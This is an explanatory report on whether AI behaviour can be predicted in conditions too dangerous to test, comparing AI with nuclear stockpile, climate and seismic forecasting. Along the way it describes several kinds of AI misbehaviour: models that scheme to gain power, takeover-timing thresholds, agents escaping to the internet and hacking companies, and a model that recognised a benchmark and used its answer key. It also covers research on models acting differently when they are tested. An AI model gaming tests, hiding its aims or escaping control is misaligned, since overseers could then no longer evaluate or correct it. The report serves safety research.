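# What it would take to predict AI behaviour in conditions that cannot be tested

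## The conditions that cannot be tested and why prediction matters there

Predicting how advanced AI systems will behave in conditions that nobody can safely test is an open problem in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep such systems from causing serious harm. The most important thing to know about a very capable system is what it would do with a real opportunity to cause irreversible harm, and the only direct way to find out is to give it that opportunity. The *critical regime* is the set of conditions in which a system could cause an irreversible catastrophe if it behaved badly. Any advance claim about behaviour there is an *extrapolation*, a prediction about conditions outside the range in which anyone has observed the system. Nuclear weapons laboratories face a similar problem when they vouch for warheads they are not allowed to detonate, as do geologists when they judge whether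 buried waste will stay in place for ten thousand years.

### How developers make and test a model

The systems discussed here are mostly large language models. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train these models in two main stages. In pretraining, the network predicts what comes next at each point in an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error in each prediction. The error that remains on unseen text is the *pretraining loss*, and a lower loss means better predictions. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as answering a question or repairing a program, and a person, another model or an automatic check scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more frequent.

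Nobody writes down the rules that the model ends up following. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess-playing program. Someone who opens the code to learn why it made a move won't find the idea "try not to lose the queen", only a vast set of connection strengths. Researchers have since learned to read some of what goes on inside such networks, though far from all of it.

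Developers therefore learn about their models largely through *evaluations*, tests that measure what a model can do (its *capability*) or tends to do (its *propensity*). A set of programming problems measures capability. To measure propensity, a tester might place the model in a simulated office with access to private emails it has no reason to open, and count how often it opens them.

Good results in one setting may not carry over to another. Training acts only on what happens during training, and many different internal procedures could earn the same scores there but behave differently in new situations. A systematic difference between the situations a model trained on and those it meets later is called *distributional shift*. Karnofsky compares the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company programmed engines to run their emission controls only during laboratory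 tests. On the road, the cars gave off up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators could catch this by testing cars on real roads and by working out how the device operated. Nobody should run the equivalent road test on an AI system that could disempower humanity. Volkswagen also intended its engines to behave differently under test, whereas a model could learn to do so without anyone intending it, particularly if it can recognise when it is being tested.

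### The first critical try

The best-known argument that this difficulty is severe comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that humanity has to get alignment right on the "first critical try", a phrase people still use to discuss the argument. *Alignment* here means getting an AI system to act as its makers intend. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the pair's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out the steps of the argument most clearly.

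Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into the period before any AI system or group of systems could kill everyone if it preferred to, and the period after. Their first premise is that this difference is directly relevant to behaviour, since only the later systems have, and correctly perceive, a realistic option of taking over. Suppose a country is thinking of making a man named Bob its dictator and first tries him out as mock dictator of a town. The country learns little from Bob's restraint, because ordering the army to intimidate parliament is a very different option from abusing pretend powers in front of townspeople who can still throw him out.

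The second premise is that nobody can safely test how the later systems behave when they have a real chance of takeover, because the test would itself be the dangerous event. Developers could give a weaker system a fake weapon to trick it into believing it had such a chance, but the system they need to know about might not be fooled and might have built a real weapon itself. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a sufficiently good theory of cognition might help. Researchers could use it to predict what internal state a system would enter on seeing a real chance, and reproduce something close to that state in the laboratory. The inference would then rest on a theory that had itself never been tested on a system with a real chance of takeover.

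Finally, nobody would be left to learn from a failure After. If all this is right, alignment methods have to work the first time, in conditions where they have never been tested. A long record of success Before is also less reassuring than it looks. Newtonian mechanics made accurate predictions in a great many domains, and only a few small anomalies, such as a drift in Mercury's orbit, hinted that it would fail for a spacecraft travelling at close to the speed of light.

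None of this makes alignment impossible in principle, and Yudkowsky has never claimed that it does. He thinks people would work out which ideas succeed if they had a century and unlimited retries, but that they won't get the retries. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) uses examples from spaceflight to show how even careful engineers can fail when they cannot retry. NASA built its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio so that engineers could repair faults remotely. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA permanently lost contact with the lander. NASA also lost contact with Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected over eleven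 months of weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted.

Yudkowsky chose these missions because they failed, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, complains in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) that the book dwells on accidents and never mentions the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that returned. The probes do support the more modest claims that a recovery mechanism can fail along with the system it is meant to rescue, and that a test on the ground can miss a process that needs eleven months in space.

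### Carlsmith's objections and his narrower problem

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubts that the lack of a second chance is frightening in itself. He points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) that anyone who wants a certain failure never to happen must avoid it on the first try and every later one. A sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because a drinker killed by poison could not learn from the mistake. So is a small experiment near a supervolcano, because it might somehow trigger an eruption that ends the human species. Neither is worrying, because failure is so unlikely. The lack of a second chance is therefore a reason to worry about AI only if there is a separate reason to think failure is likely.

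People sometimes get complicated things right the first time. Carlsmith gives the example of the moon landing, which he says worked because engineers first practised in lower-stakes settings that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. He thinks the core worry about AI is that no such practice is possible. That might be true, but it does not follow from having only one attempt.

Carlsmith also questions whether the critical moment has to arrive. Developers and governments could aim to make the world strong enough that no single AI system would succeed in taking over if it tried. He is less hopeful about groups of systems. The natural defence against a superhuman AI hacker is to have other superhuman systems do cybersecurity, and those defenders might be able to take over if they coordinated. Even without coordinating, many systems could seize power within a short period, such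 as during a war, and leave humans unable to recover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that having AI systems police one another can also be tried for real only once.

In a later essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith calls his version of the problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers must ensure that AI systems reject catastrophically dangerous options, but they can train and test the systems only on safe inputs. A system needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every one imaginable. The task is not always hard. For example, Carlsmith is quite confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one.

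He lists five things that make AI a harder case than the friend:

- Developers may be unable to judge behaviour even on safe inputs, and so may reward lies that they cannot detect.
- They may see bad behaviour clearly and still fail to train it away. Prompts that talk a model out of its safeguards are a familiar example.
- Some inputs would be safe to use but are out of reach, such as a large supply of tasks that each take months.
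- The model may be working against the tests.
- Its internal workings are largely opaque.

Fewer inputs are also safe to test as AI systems become more capable. A system good enough at hacking might be dangerous to run behind most computer security, and one good enough at manipulation might be dangerous to talk to at length. The range of conditions that developers can test can therefore narrow while they need to predict behaviour further outside it.

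### How much carries over

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano separated the claim that alignment has to be right on the first critical try from the claim that earlier experiments and failures can teach researchers nothing about that try. He accepted the first, rejected the second, and accused Yudkowsky of equivocating between them. Yudkowsky considers it a gross misreading to attribute the second claim to him.

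Developers can learn a great deal from safe tests and from deployment. As Carlsmith notes, researchers can put a model through a huge variety of safe situations at computer speed, isolate the variables that lead to a bad response, and repeat the exercise after every change in training, which psychologists cannot do with people. Barak expects developers to learn even more from deployment. He argues that capabilities grow continuously, so developers face a long sequence of problems and at each stage need only generalise from the first *n* of them to number *n* + 1. If alignment is going badly, he expects accidents of increasing size to make this clear well before one kills everyone.

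Part of that forecast has held up, because serious failures did appear while people could still respond. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI escaped in May 2026, reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. It is harder to tell whether a remedy for those failures would also hold in the critical regime.

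Yudkowsky replied to Barak that a gradual move from survivable failures to fatal ones does not remove the need to generalise from one to the other. A commenter under Barak's post showed how a gradual change could have an abrupt effect. Suppose a system's estimate of its chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and the system acts only when the estimate reaches 23 per cent. Its behaviour looks perfect for 22 days. A cautious developer who could deceive it into estimating five points too high would provoke the attempt on day 18, when the real chance of success was 18 per cent. If the threshold were 99 per cent, the same deception would provoke an attempt with a 94 per cent chance of success, and the developer would not know the threshold in advance.

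Another commenter considered *scheming* systems, which feign good behaviour to gain power later. Let X be the capability level above which such a system can reliably hide, and Y the level at which takeover becomes possible. If Y is far above X, researchers can study only schemers below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. Barak finds it implausible that successive generations of models would hide a shared aim without ever revealing it by mistake, especially with many copies running at several companies.

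These simple models suggest that the disagreement is about quantities, but they can't resolve it, because nobody has measured X, Y or the threshold. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2026 post, Sam Marks, one of his critics, wrote that every level of AI capability carries some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that preparatory work with weaker systems can change that probability substantially. The size of the change depends on how much time is available, how well people use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Yudkowsky accepts that earlier work helps but doubts that it helps enough. Another participant called the dispute quantitative, a matter of how much learning transfers, and thought that the post's arguments could not determine the amount. That seems right, and the same is true of the optimists' arguments.

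Evidence about present models does not supply the missing number. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (writing as evhub) judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about later ones. Despite his confidence in experiment, Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, according to Patel's notes to a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026).

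### Predictive science and four fields that practise it

In this report, a *predictive science* is a field that can state the quantity it predicts, the likely error, and the range of conditions over which both hold. For example, an engineer can say that a spring will stretch two centimetres for each kilogram, give or take one per cent, up to a load of ten kilograms, beyond which the metal deforms and the rule fails. An evaluation in which a model refused 99 per cent of harmful requests provides a quantity and, with enough trials, an error for requests of the same kind, but it does not provide a range of validity that extends to the critical regime.

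Four established fields make predictions of this sort about conditions they cannot try, helped by physical laws that hold inside and outside the laboratory.

*Weapons stockpile assessment* means judging whether ageing nuclear warheads would still perform as designed. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, and its laboratories have since relied on computer simulation, non-nuclear experiments, inspection of stored warheads and records of past tests.

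Climate scientists predict how much the Earth will warm as greenhouse gases rise above any level in the instrumental record. Their models combine the physics of the atmosphere and oceans with approximations for processes too small to simulate, such as cloud formation. They check the models against recent measurements and traces of ancient climates.

Seismic hazard analysis estimates the probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength within a set period, often fifty years. Designers of dams and nuclear plants need this probability for earthquakes rarer than any in the local record, so analysts combine earthquake catalogues with studies of faults and models of how shaking weakens with distance.

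*Waste-repository safety assessment* estimates how much radioactivity could escape from a deep underground store over ten thousand years or, under some regulations, a million. Assessors model container corrosion, groundwater flow and the chemistry of the surrounding rock, and nobody alive today will be able to check their estimates against the outcome.

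## Why physical sciences can predict beyond their tests

A model that matches every observation so far may still be wrong about conditions nobody has observed. Engineers often judge a computer model by comparing its output with experimental data. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* that agreement shows only that the model can predict those quantities under those conditions. They argue that, for physical systems, the justification for predicting beyond those quantities and conditions depends on how scientists build the models.

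Such predictions rest on a theory that nobody doubts in the conditions of interest, such as the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. But the theory is incomplete. To work out how a liquid will move through a pipeline, an engineer needs to know its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing), which the conservation laws do not supply. The engineer fills the gap with a less reliable *embedded model*, often a formula fitted to measurements. Oliver and colleagues write the trusted theory as R(u, τ; r) = 0, where u is the state of the system, r describes the situation, and τ is the quantity that the theory needs but cannot supply. The engineer replaces τ with τₘ + ε, the embedded model plus an estimate of its error. Because the error term is added to the embedded model, where the uncertainty arises, measurements of one output, such as the pressure at the inlet, also help to estimate the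 error in another output that nobody can measure in advance.

Engineers must use an embedded model only within the range where it has been calibrated and tested, but the model as a whole can still extrapolate. For example, a liquid's viscosity measured in a small rotating instrument will hold in a pipeline that nobody has built yet, provided the temperatures and stresses there, which determine the viscosity, stay within the range that the instrument covered.

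This suggests four requirements for a justified extrapolation. The same laws must hold in the new conditions. Scientists must have established those laws independently of the system they are predicting, so that the laws do more than summarise its past behaviour. They must know what the system is made of. Finally, studying the system must not change it.

### How the four fields compare

The basic laws still hold in untested conditions in all four fields. A warmer atmosphere still conserves energy, and plutonium in an old warhead decays at the rate that physicists measured in fresh samples. The embedded models are less certain to hold. Climate modellers tune their approximations for clouds to the present climate, and these may miss how clouds behave in a much warmer one. Repository assessors can watch a metal corrode for a few decades at most, so they have to assume that the same process will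 govern it for thousands of years.

Models in the physical sciences vary in how independent they are of the data they have to explain. Physicists measured in the laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, without using the temperature record that climate models have to explain. The computer codes that simulate nuclear warheads are less independent than the physics in them suggests. *Use of the QMU Methodology* (National Academies, 2009), part of a review of the American weapons laboratories, describes how code users set adjustable "knobs" to values that seem reasonable and best fit a chosen set of data. They then compare the simulations with measurements, often from old underground explosions. A good match obtained that way is weaker evidence than a prediction made before the measurement.

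Weapons scientists know what a weapon is made of, because their laboratories designed it and can take examples apart. Repository engineers choose the container but have to accept the rock as it is, and they can sample it only through boreholes and tunnels. Seismologists know the least about what they study, because the part of a fault that matters lies kilometres down and nobody can measure the stress along it. None of these systems changes its behaviour because someone is studying it.

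| Field | Laws it rests on | What researchers can test in parts | What they leave to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons stockpile assessment | Nuclear physics, radioactive decay, conservation laws | Material properties, detonators, aged plutonium, implosions that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction | Processes that the codes omit or treat crudely; how far old test data apply to an aged or altered warhead |
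| Climate science | Conservation laws, thermodynamics, absorption of radiation by gases | Gas absorption, cloud processes in today's atmosphere | How to approximate clouds and other small-scale processes in a warmer climate |
| Seismic hazard analysis | Mechanics of rock, the long-term balance of plate motion; no accepted law of timing | Rock friction, present plate motion, shaking from smaller earthquakes | The largest possible earthquake, which fault segments can break together, which model of recurrence to use |
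| Waste-repository safety assessment | Radioactive decay, chemistry, groundwater flow | Corrosion, dissolving of the waste, movement of water through rock | Which future events to include; whether slow processes continue as measured |

Some physical sciences share AI research's difficulty with prediction. Seismic hazard analysis, for example, has no accepted law of when earthquakes occur. In 2025 Japan's Earthquake Research Committee revised its forecast of a great earthquake in the Nankai Trough, off the country's Pacific coast. *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, reports that the committee changed the thirty-year probability from about 80 per cent to a range of about 60 to 90 per cent or higher, and for the first time listed a second range beside it, 20 to 50 per cent. The higher range comes from a model that uses records of how far past earthquakes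 lifted the ground, and the lower one from a model that considers mainly the intervals between earthquakes. Asia Business Daily reported that the committee found it difficult to determine which was scientifically superior. This is *structural uncertainty*, doubt about whether a model has the right form rather than about the numbers that go into it. Better records of uplift would narrow the higher range but would not show which model is right.

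### A wrong maximum at Tohoku

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku, in north-eastern Japan, sent a tsunami over ten-metre sea walls and killed more than 19,000 people. Government forecasters had estimated a 99 per cent chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off part of that coast within thirty years. The Tohoku earthquake released about 150 times as much energy as an earthquake of that size, according to *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012). The 2010 national hazard map had put the chance of such strong shaking at less than 0.1 per cent in thirty years. One unlikely event does not prove a forecast wrong, but the Japanese earthquakes that had killed ten or more people since 1979 also struck places where the mapmakers gave relatively low probabilities.

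The mapmakers divided the Japan Trench, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides beneath another, into segments. They expected the largest earthquakes there to be between magnitude 7 and 8 because they assumed that different segments would not break at the same time, but in 2011 five segments broke together.

A theory about the age and speed of sinking plates supported the low maximum. In 1980 two seismologists, Ruff and Kanamori, compared the largest known earthquakes at the world's trenches and found magnitude 9 earthquakes only where a plate less than 80 million years old was sinking faster than 50 millimetres a year. Young plates are warmer and more buoyant, which would plausibly make them press harder against the plate above and store more strain. But magnitude 9 earthquakes happen less than once a decade worldwide, and instruments that measure them reliably date only from about 1950.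 Seismologists had mistaken the largest earthquake on a short record for the largest that could occur. In 2004 an earthquake of magnitude 9.3 struck off Sumatra, where the theory predicted a maximum of about 8, and with newer data the correlation disappeared. Geologists had also published evidence of a huge tsunami at Tohoku in the year 869. Stein and colleagues explain that the official map did not yet reflect the revised ideas.

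A more reliable physical constraint was available. *Tohoku earthquake* (Kagan and Jackson, 2011) uses a principle called moment conservation, under which earthquakes must, over the centuries, account for the plate motion that does not happen by quiet sliding. Geology and satellite measurements show how fast two plates converge. Small earthquakes are numerous but account for too little of this motion, so large ones must account for the rest. Kagan and Jackson calculate how large the biggest must be from the rate of convergence, how often moderate earthquakes occur, and how quickly their frequency falls as size increases. They get magnitude 9.0 to 9.7 for all the major trenches, whereas the official maximum for the Tohoku area was about 7.7. They wrote after the disaster, but estimates between 8.5 and 9.6 had been appearing in print since 1997.

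Even this method has models built into it. The analyst has to estimate the width of the zone that sticks and slips, the stiffness of the rock, and the share of the motion that earthquakes release. An error of a factor of two in any of these changes the estimated magnitude by about 0.6. The budget alone did not rule out the official maximum, because seismologists could assume, and did, that much of the plate motion off Tohoku happened without earthquakes. Satellite data from the decade before 2011 suggested otherwise. The method also constrains timing much less than magnitude. Kagan and Jackson estimate that earthquakes this large recur off Tohoku every 300 to 400 years, while another group proposed 500 to 1,000.

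### Plutonium ageing

Weapons scientists have better laws and a system they understand better, but their forecasts have changed too. A *pit* is the plutonium core that starts a warhead's nuclear explosion. Most pits in the American stockpile are at least 30 years old, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons*. Plutonium is radioactive, so a pit's composition slowly changes. In *Pit Lifetime*, Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007) reviewed the evidence for JASON, an independent panel of scientists who advise the US government. They found that scientists could calculate this change with confidence, and that this change alone would imply pit lifetimes of several hundred to over a thousand years.

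Radioactive decay also damages the surrounding metal. In *In Their Own Words* (Migliori 2016), Albert Migliori, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, works out how much. Each decay releases enough energy to heat about a million plutonium atoms above their melting point. A plutonium-239 atom lasts about a trillion seconds on average before it decays, so a typical atom is in a melted region about once every million seconds, or roughly every two weeks. The metal then solidifies, which repairs much of the damage but not all of it. Only about 0.003 per cent of the plutonium decays each year, so losing one per cent would take some 350 years. Yet when Migliori's team measured the metal's resistance to compression after about eight years at room temperature, it was changing by 0.2 per cent a year, about 70 times faster. The researchers had to measure that figure because the law of decay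 gave them no direct way to calculate it.

Before 2006 the usual estimate of a plutonium pit's life was 45 to 60 years. To improve on it, the weapons laboratories aged plutonium artificially by mixing in plutonium-238, which decays much faster, so that damage and helium bubbles built up in years instead of decades (Nuclear Weapons & Materials Monitor, 2012). In 2006 the laboratories raised the estimated minimum to 85 years, and JASON judged that most types would last more than a century. Hemley and colleagues wanted the artificial ageing to continue, because samples effectively older than any warhead would let researchers interpolate instead of extrapolate. By 2012 these samples had reached an equivalent age of 150 years, and a senior Livermore official said that "no unexpected aging issues" had appeared, according to the Arms Control Association.

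Theory added to what the samples could show. Radiation in reactors can make metals swell by forming tiny voids inside them, and scientists had feared the same in pits. Nobody had found such voids in aged plutonium. In other materials, swelling begins gradually after a delay, and estimates based on them suggested that any swelling in pits would not be significant for several more decades. Hemley and colleagues found a theoretical argument even more reassuring. Calculations for this form of plutonium showed that an extra atom squeezed into the crystal expands it by less than a missing atom shrinks it, so the damage should not create the strain that voids relieve.

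There was no such reassurance about strength. Laboratory tests showed that plutonium grows stronger with age, but those tests deformed it slowly at everyday temperatures and pressures. A pit has to implode in a fraction of a second, and Hemley and colleagues said that the relevance of the slow tests to nuclear performance was unclear. The problem remained in 2019, when JASON wrote to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the stockpile. In the letter, which NNSA (2020) passed on to Congress, JASON reported no impending problems but warned that the simulation codes could be "out of their domain of validity" for aged pits. JASON also called for research to determine the timescales on which ageing might degrade performance unacceptably. The Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* reports that the physicist Steve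 Fetter took this to mean that earlier work had not established those timescales.

The latest assessment is JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (March 2026). Tests before 2010 had shown no degradation in the properties relevant to performance, but some effects began to appear after 2010, both in plutonium as old as the stockpile's and in artificially aged samples. JASON concluded that the changes are gradual and do not cast doubt on how weapons would perform now, but that reliably predicting later effects will need further experiments, computation and theory. These findings do not overturn the century-long estimates, but outsiders cannot judge how much margin is left because NNSA released only an executive summary of the report (Liang, 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*).

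### Measuring nearness to past tests

Deciding whether a code is outside its domain of validity requires judging how far the new problem lies from the old tests. Even if a laboratory knew exactly how wrong its code was on every past experiment, the 2009 National Academies committee said it is still "not clear how to assess the proximity of a new problem" to that experience, or how likely it is that the next error will resemble the earlier ones. Such assessments rely heavily on expert judgement. The laboratories do compare each performance margin with its uncertainty, but that calculation uses the same codes, and the committee noted that the codes leave out some physical processes, perhaps including important ones that nobody has recognised.

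This difficulty matters in practice because engineers have to refurbish old warheads. The National Academies' *Overview* of the same review records NNSA's worry that many small changes would gradually take a warhead away from the tested design of its predecessors. Each change may look harmless, but there is no agreed way to measure how far all of them together move the warhead from that design. JASON's 2019 letter noted that modifying a warhead's explosives could increase its margin for error, but might also move it away from the underground tests on which its certification depends.

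Scientists can partly solve the problem by following the rule about embedded models. If they know that a material's strength depends on temperature, pressure, age and speed of deformation, they can check whether each stays within the range they have tested, but they cannot do this for a variable nobody has identified. A full test of the warhead might reveal such a variable, but the United States no longer conducts these tests.

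### The conditions applied to AI

AI researchers have one advantage over all of these scientists. Nothing about the learning process is hidden, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Researchers choose the network's structure, the data and the measure of error, and they write the rule that changes the weights. In its simplest form the rule is θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ), where θₜ is all the weights at step t, L is the error, and η sets the size of the step. ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the rule subtracts it. Researchers can record every weight and every activation (an intermediate number the network computes while handling an input). They can also repeat experiments quickly. Seismologists may wait more than a decade for another magnitude 9 earthquake, whereas an AI researcher can change one sentence in a model's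 instructions and run the model a thousand times in an afternoon. Retraining the largest models from scratch is far more expensive, but researchers can retrain smaller ones too.

Researchers lack an accepted theory for predicting behaviour from these records. Simon and colleagues attribute the gap to complexity, since an enormous number of weights interact nonlinearly and the training data cannot be described simply. They expect a theory they call learning mechanics to close part of this gap. For now, developers train networks with methods found largely by trial and error.

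The requirement that the same laws hold is easy to meet at the level of arithmetic, because a network carries out the same operations on a dangerous input as on a safe one. Anyone with the weights and the exact input can calculate the output. This is little help with the critical regime, because nobody can write out in advance the months of messages, files and search results that a future system would encounter there, and its weights do not exist before training. A useful law would have to be coarser, such as one that relates how developers trained a model to what it does when it gains a new kind of power. Weapons scientists were in a similar position. They knew the exact rate of decay but still had to find out how decay changes the metal.

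Independence is harder to achieve, because most of what researchers know about how models behave comes from watching similar models in safe conditions. A regularity found that way, even with a sensible explanation, deserves about as much confidence as the 1980 theory about young plates. Some numbers do carry over from small experiments, much as a viscosity does. Simon and colleagues note that developers use results from small models to choose training settings for large ones and to allocate computing power. But no established measurement on a small model reliably predicts how a much larger one will behave when it has a chance to do harm. Developers know a model's make-up down to every weight, but they know only partly what the weights do together. Unlike a warhead, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

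Judging how close a new situation is to past tests is harder for AI than for plutonium. Weapons scientists can name temperature, pressure and age as variables that matter, but there is no agreed list of the variables that determine whether a model that behaves well in a simulated office would also behave well when given a real opportunity to seize power. Researchers can experiment freely in safe tests, so they can look for these variables by changing one feature at a time and recording which changes affect behaviour. However often they repeated this search, it would miss any variable that starts to matter only in conditions that cannot be tested.

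## Whether AI is a target like physics or like economics

A *reactive target* changes its behaviour because someone predicts, measures or regulates it, whereas plutonium decays at the same rate whether or not anyone measures it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces worries about reactive targets to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would lead people to act differently and so invalidate itself, and he thought this separated forecasts about society from forecasts about nature. If AI systems react in this way, a long record of correct predictions about them may stop being a guide once oversight changes.

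### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that a statistical model of an economy can forecast well for years and still be useless for judging a new policy. The equations in such a model summarise decisions that people make based on what they expect. A new policy changes their expectations, so they decide differently and the old equations no longer hold.

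One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machinery. Suppose a machine costs $100, it loses 15 per cent of its value each year, and borrowing costs 14 per cent a year. A firm that buys the machine, uses it for a year and then sells it pays $114 including interest and gets $85 back, so the year's use costs $29.

Now the government offers a 10 per cent credit. If firms expect the credit to be permanent, the machine costs them $102.60 with interest, but its resale value falls by a tenth, to $76.50, because the next buyer could get the credit on a new one. The year's use costs $26.10, a saving of $2.90. If firms know that the credit will end within the year, they still pay $102.60 but can sell the machine for the full $85. The year's use costs $17.60, a saving of $11.40, which is almost four times the saving under a permanent credit.

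An economist who had measured how firms respond to permanent tax changes would badly underestimate how much they would buy under a temporary tax credit, even with perfect data. Lucas considered a credit that lasts one year on average and then disappears for five. He calculated that its effect would be about 4.5 times the standard estimate, though he expected that modelling delays more realistically would lower the ratio somewhat.

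Lucas thought economists could forecast how people would respond to a stable rule that everyone understands, but not to a series of improvised decisions. The calculation above works because the economist knows what firms want and what they believe about the credit. Similarly, for a prediction about an AI system to hold after oversight changes, it would have to draw on what the system is trying to achieve and what it believes about its situation, not just on how often it has behaved well.

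### Goodhart's law and performative prediction

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Goodhart's law now usually refers to the broader claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways this happens. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get some who play badly, because height and skill are only partly correlated. Optimizing hard for a measure can also move a system into a range where the correlation no longer exists. Sometimes the measure and the goal are correlated only because they share a cause. Well-informed answers may tend to be long, for example, but rewarding length does not make answers better informed. Finally, whoever is being measured may manipulate the measure on purpose.

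The damage depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple case, M = G + ξ, in which the measured score M is the true quality G plus an error ξ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak. If extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme quality, the top scores come mostly from large errors, and among those scores, higher ones go with lower quality.

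Deliberate manipulation is harder to study in advance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives formulas for what happens when training optimizes too hard for an imperfect measure of quality. It advises caution in extrapolating from them, because the models in the experiments were too weak to manipulate the measure and the formulas may fail for models that can.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave reactive prediction a general mathematical form in 2020. Machine learning researchers normally assume that data come from a fixed source. In *performative prediction*, the source, D(θ), depends on θ, the settings of the deployed predictive model. For example, a traffic service that predicts an empty road will send drivers onto it. If a video site predicts that a visitor will enjoy a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes a click more likely.

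A forecast can still come true after people react to it. Suppose a traffic service announces that a fraction ŷ of drivers will use a bridge, and the fraction who then use it is 0.8 − 0.6ŷ. If the service announces 20 per cent, 68 per cent use the bridge, but if it announces 50 per cent, 50 per cent do. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed in 1954 that a forecast that comes true in this way exists whenever the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain.

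Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasters can efficiently find calibrated predictions even when outcomes respond abruptly to the forecast. *Calibrated* means that events given a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time. The paper also shows that a perfectly calibrated forecast may explain none of the variation in outcomes. The method requires repeated observations of outcomes, and its guaranteed limit on error shrinks only as the number of observations grows. The theorem therefore answers Morgenstern's objection, but it is little help with catastrophe because nobody could collect such a series of observations in the critical regime.

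### Evidence that models react to tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had noticed the oddly specific questions in BrowseComp, a test of web research, and guessed that it was taking that test. The model then found the answer key and used it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) discusses this incident along with evidence that models recognise tests more often than they say so. Anthropic used a method for interpreting internal activations and found signs of test recognition in about 26 per cent of problems in a programming benchmark, 16 per cent of a test of destructive coding, and under 1 per cent of real conversations from users who had agreed to take part.

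Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the same gap in six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They compared each model's activations on 16 pairs of prompts, one saying that the model was talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. They used the difference as a *probe*, a direction in the activations along which they could score new prompts. At each model's best layer, the probe scored a benchmark prompt as more test-like than a real user's prompt more than 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness, and the probe's score was only weakly related to what the model wrote. The separation is modest and may partly reflect style, since benchmark questions are also written differently from ordinary requests. Still, a developer who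 only searches a model's written reasoning for mentions of a test could miss much of its evaluation awareness.

Recognising a test matters here only if it changes a model's behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested whether it does by intervening on models' reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that covert behaviour increased when the experimenters suppressed reasoning about the situation, and decreased when they introduced thoughts of being in an evaluation. Training against scheming also reduced covert behaviour, but it made models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising tests better.

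Other researchers change the activations directly, a technique called *steering*. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Abdelnabi and Salem steered QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, while it answered 100 requests from a benchmark of harmful tasks. Without steering, the model showed awareness of being tested in 22.9 per cent of cases. Steering one way reduced this to zero, and the other way raised it to 54.7 per cent. Compliance with harmful requests changed too, but steering might have affected it directly as well as through awareness.

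Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two effects in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They found the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the model's reasoning, and held those neurons at their average activity in the other sentences. The rate of stated awareness, which had ranged from 12.6 to 51.8 per cent across models and benchmarks, fell to at most 1.4 per cent. Doing the same to random neurons had little effect. In QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell, but the missing sentences about tests explained only 4 to 10 per cent of that fall. About half of the lost refusals returned when they preserved the part of the neurons' output that directly promotes refusal.

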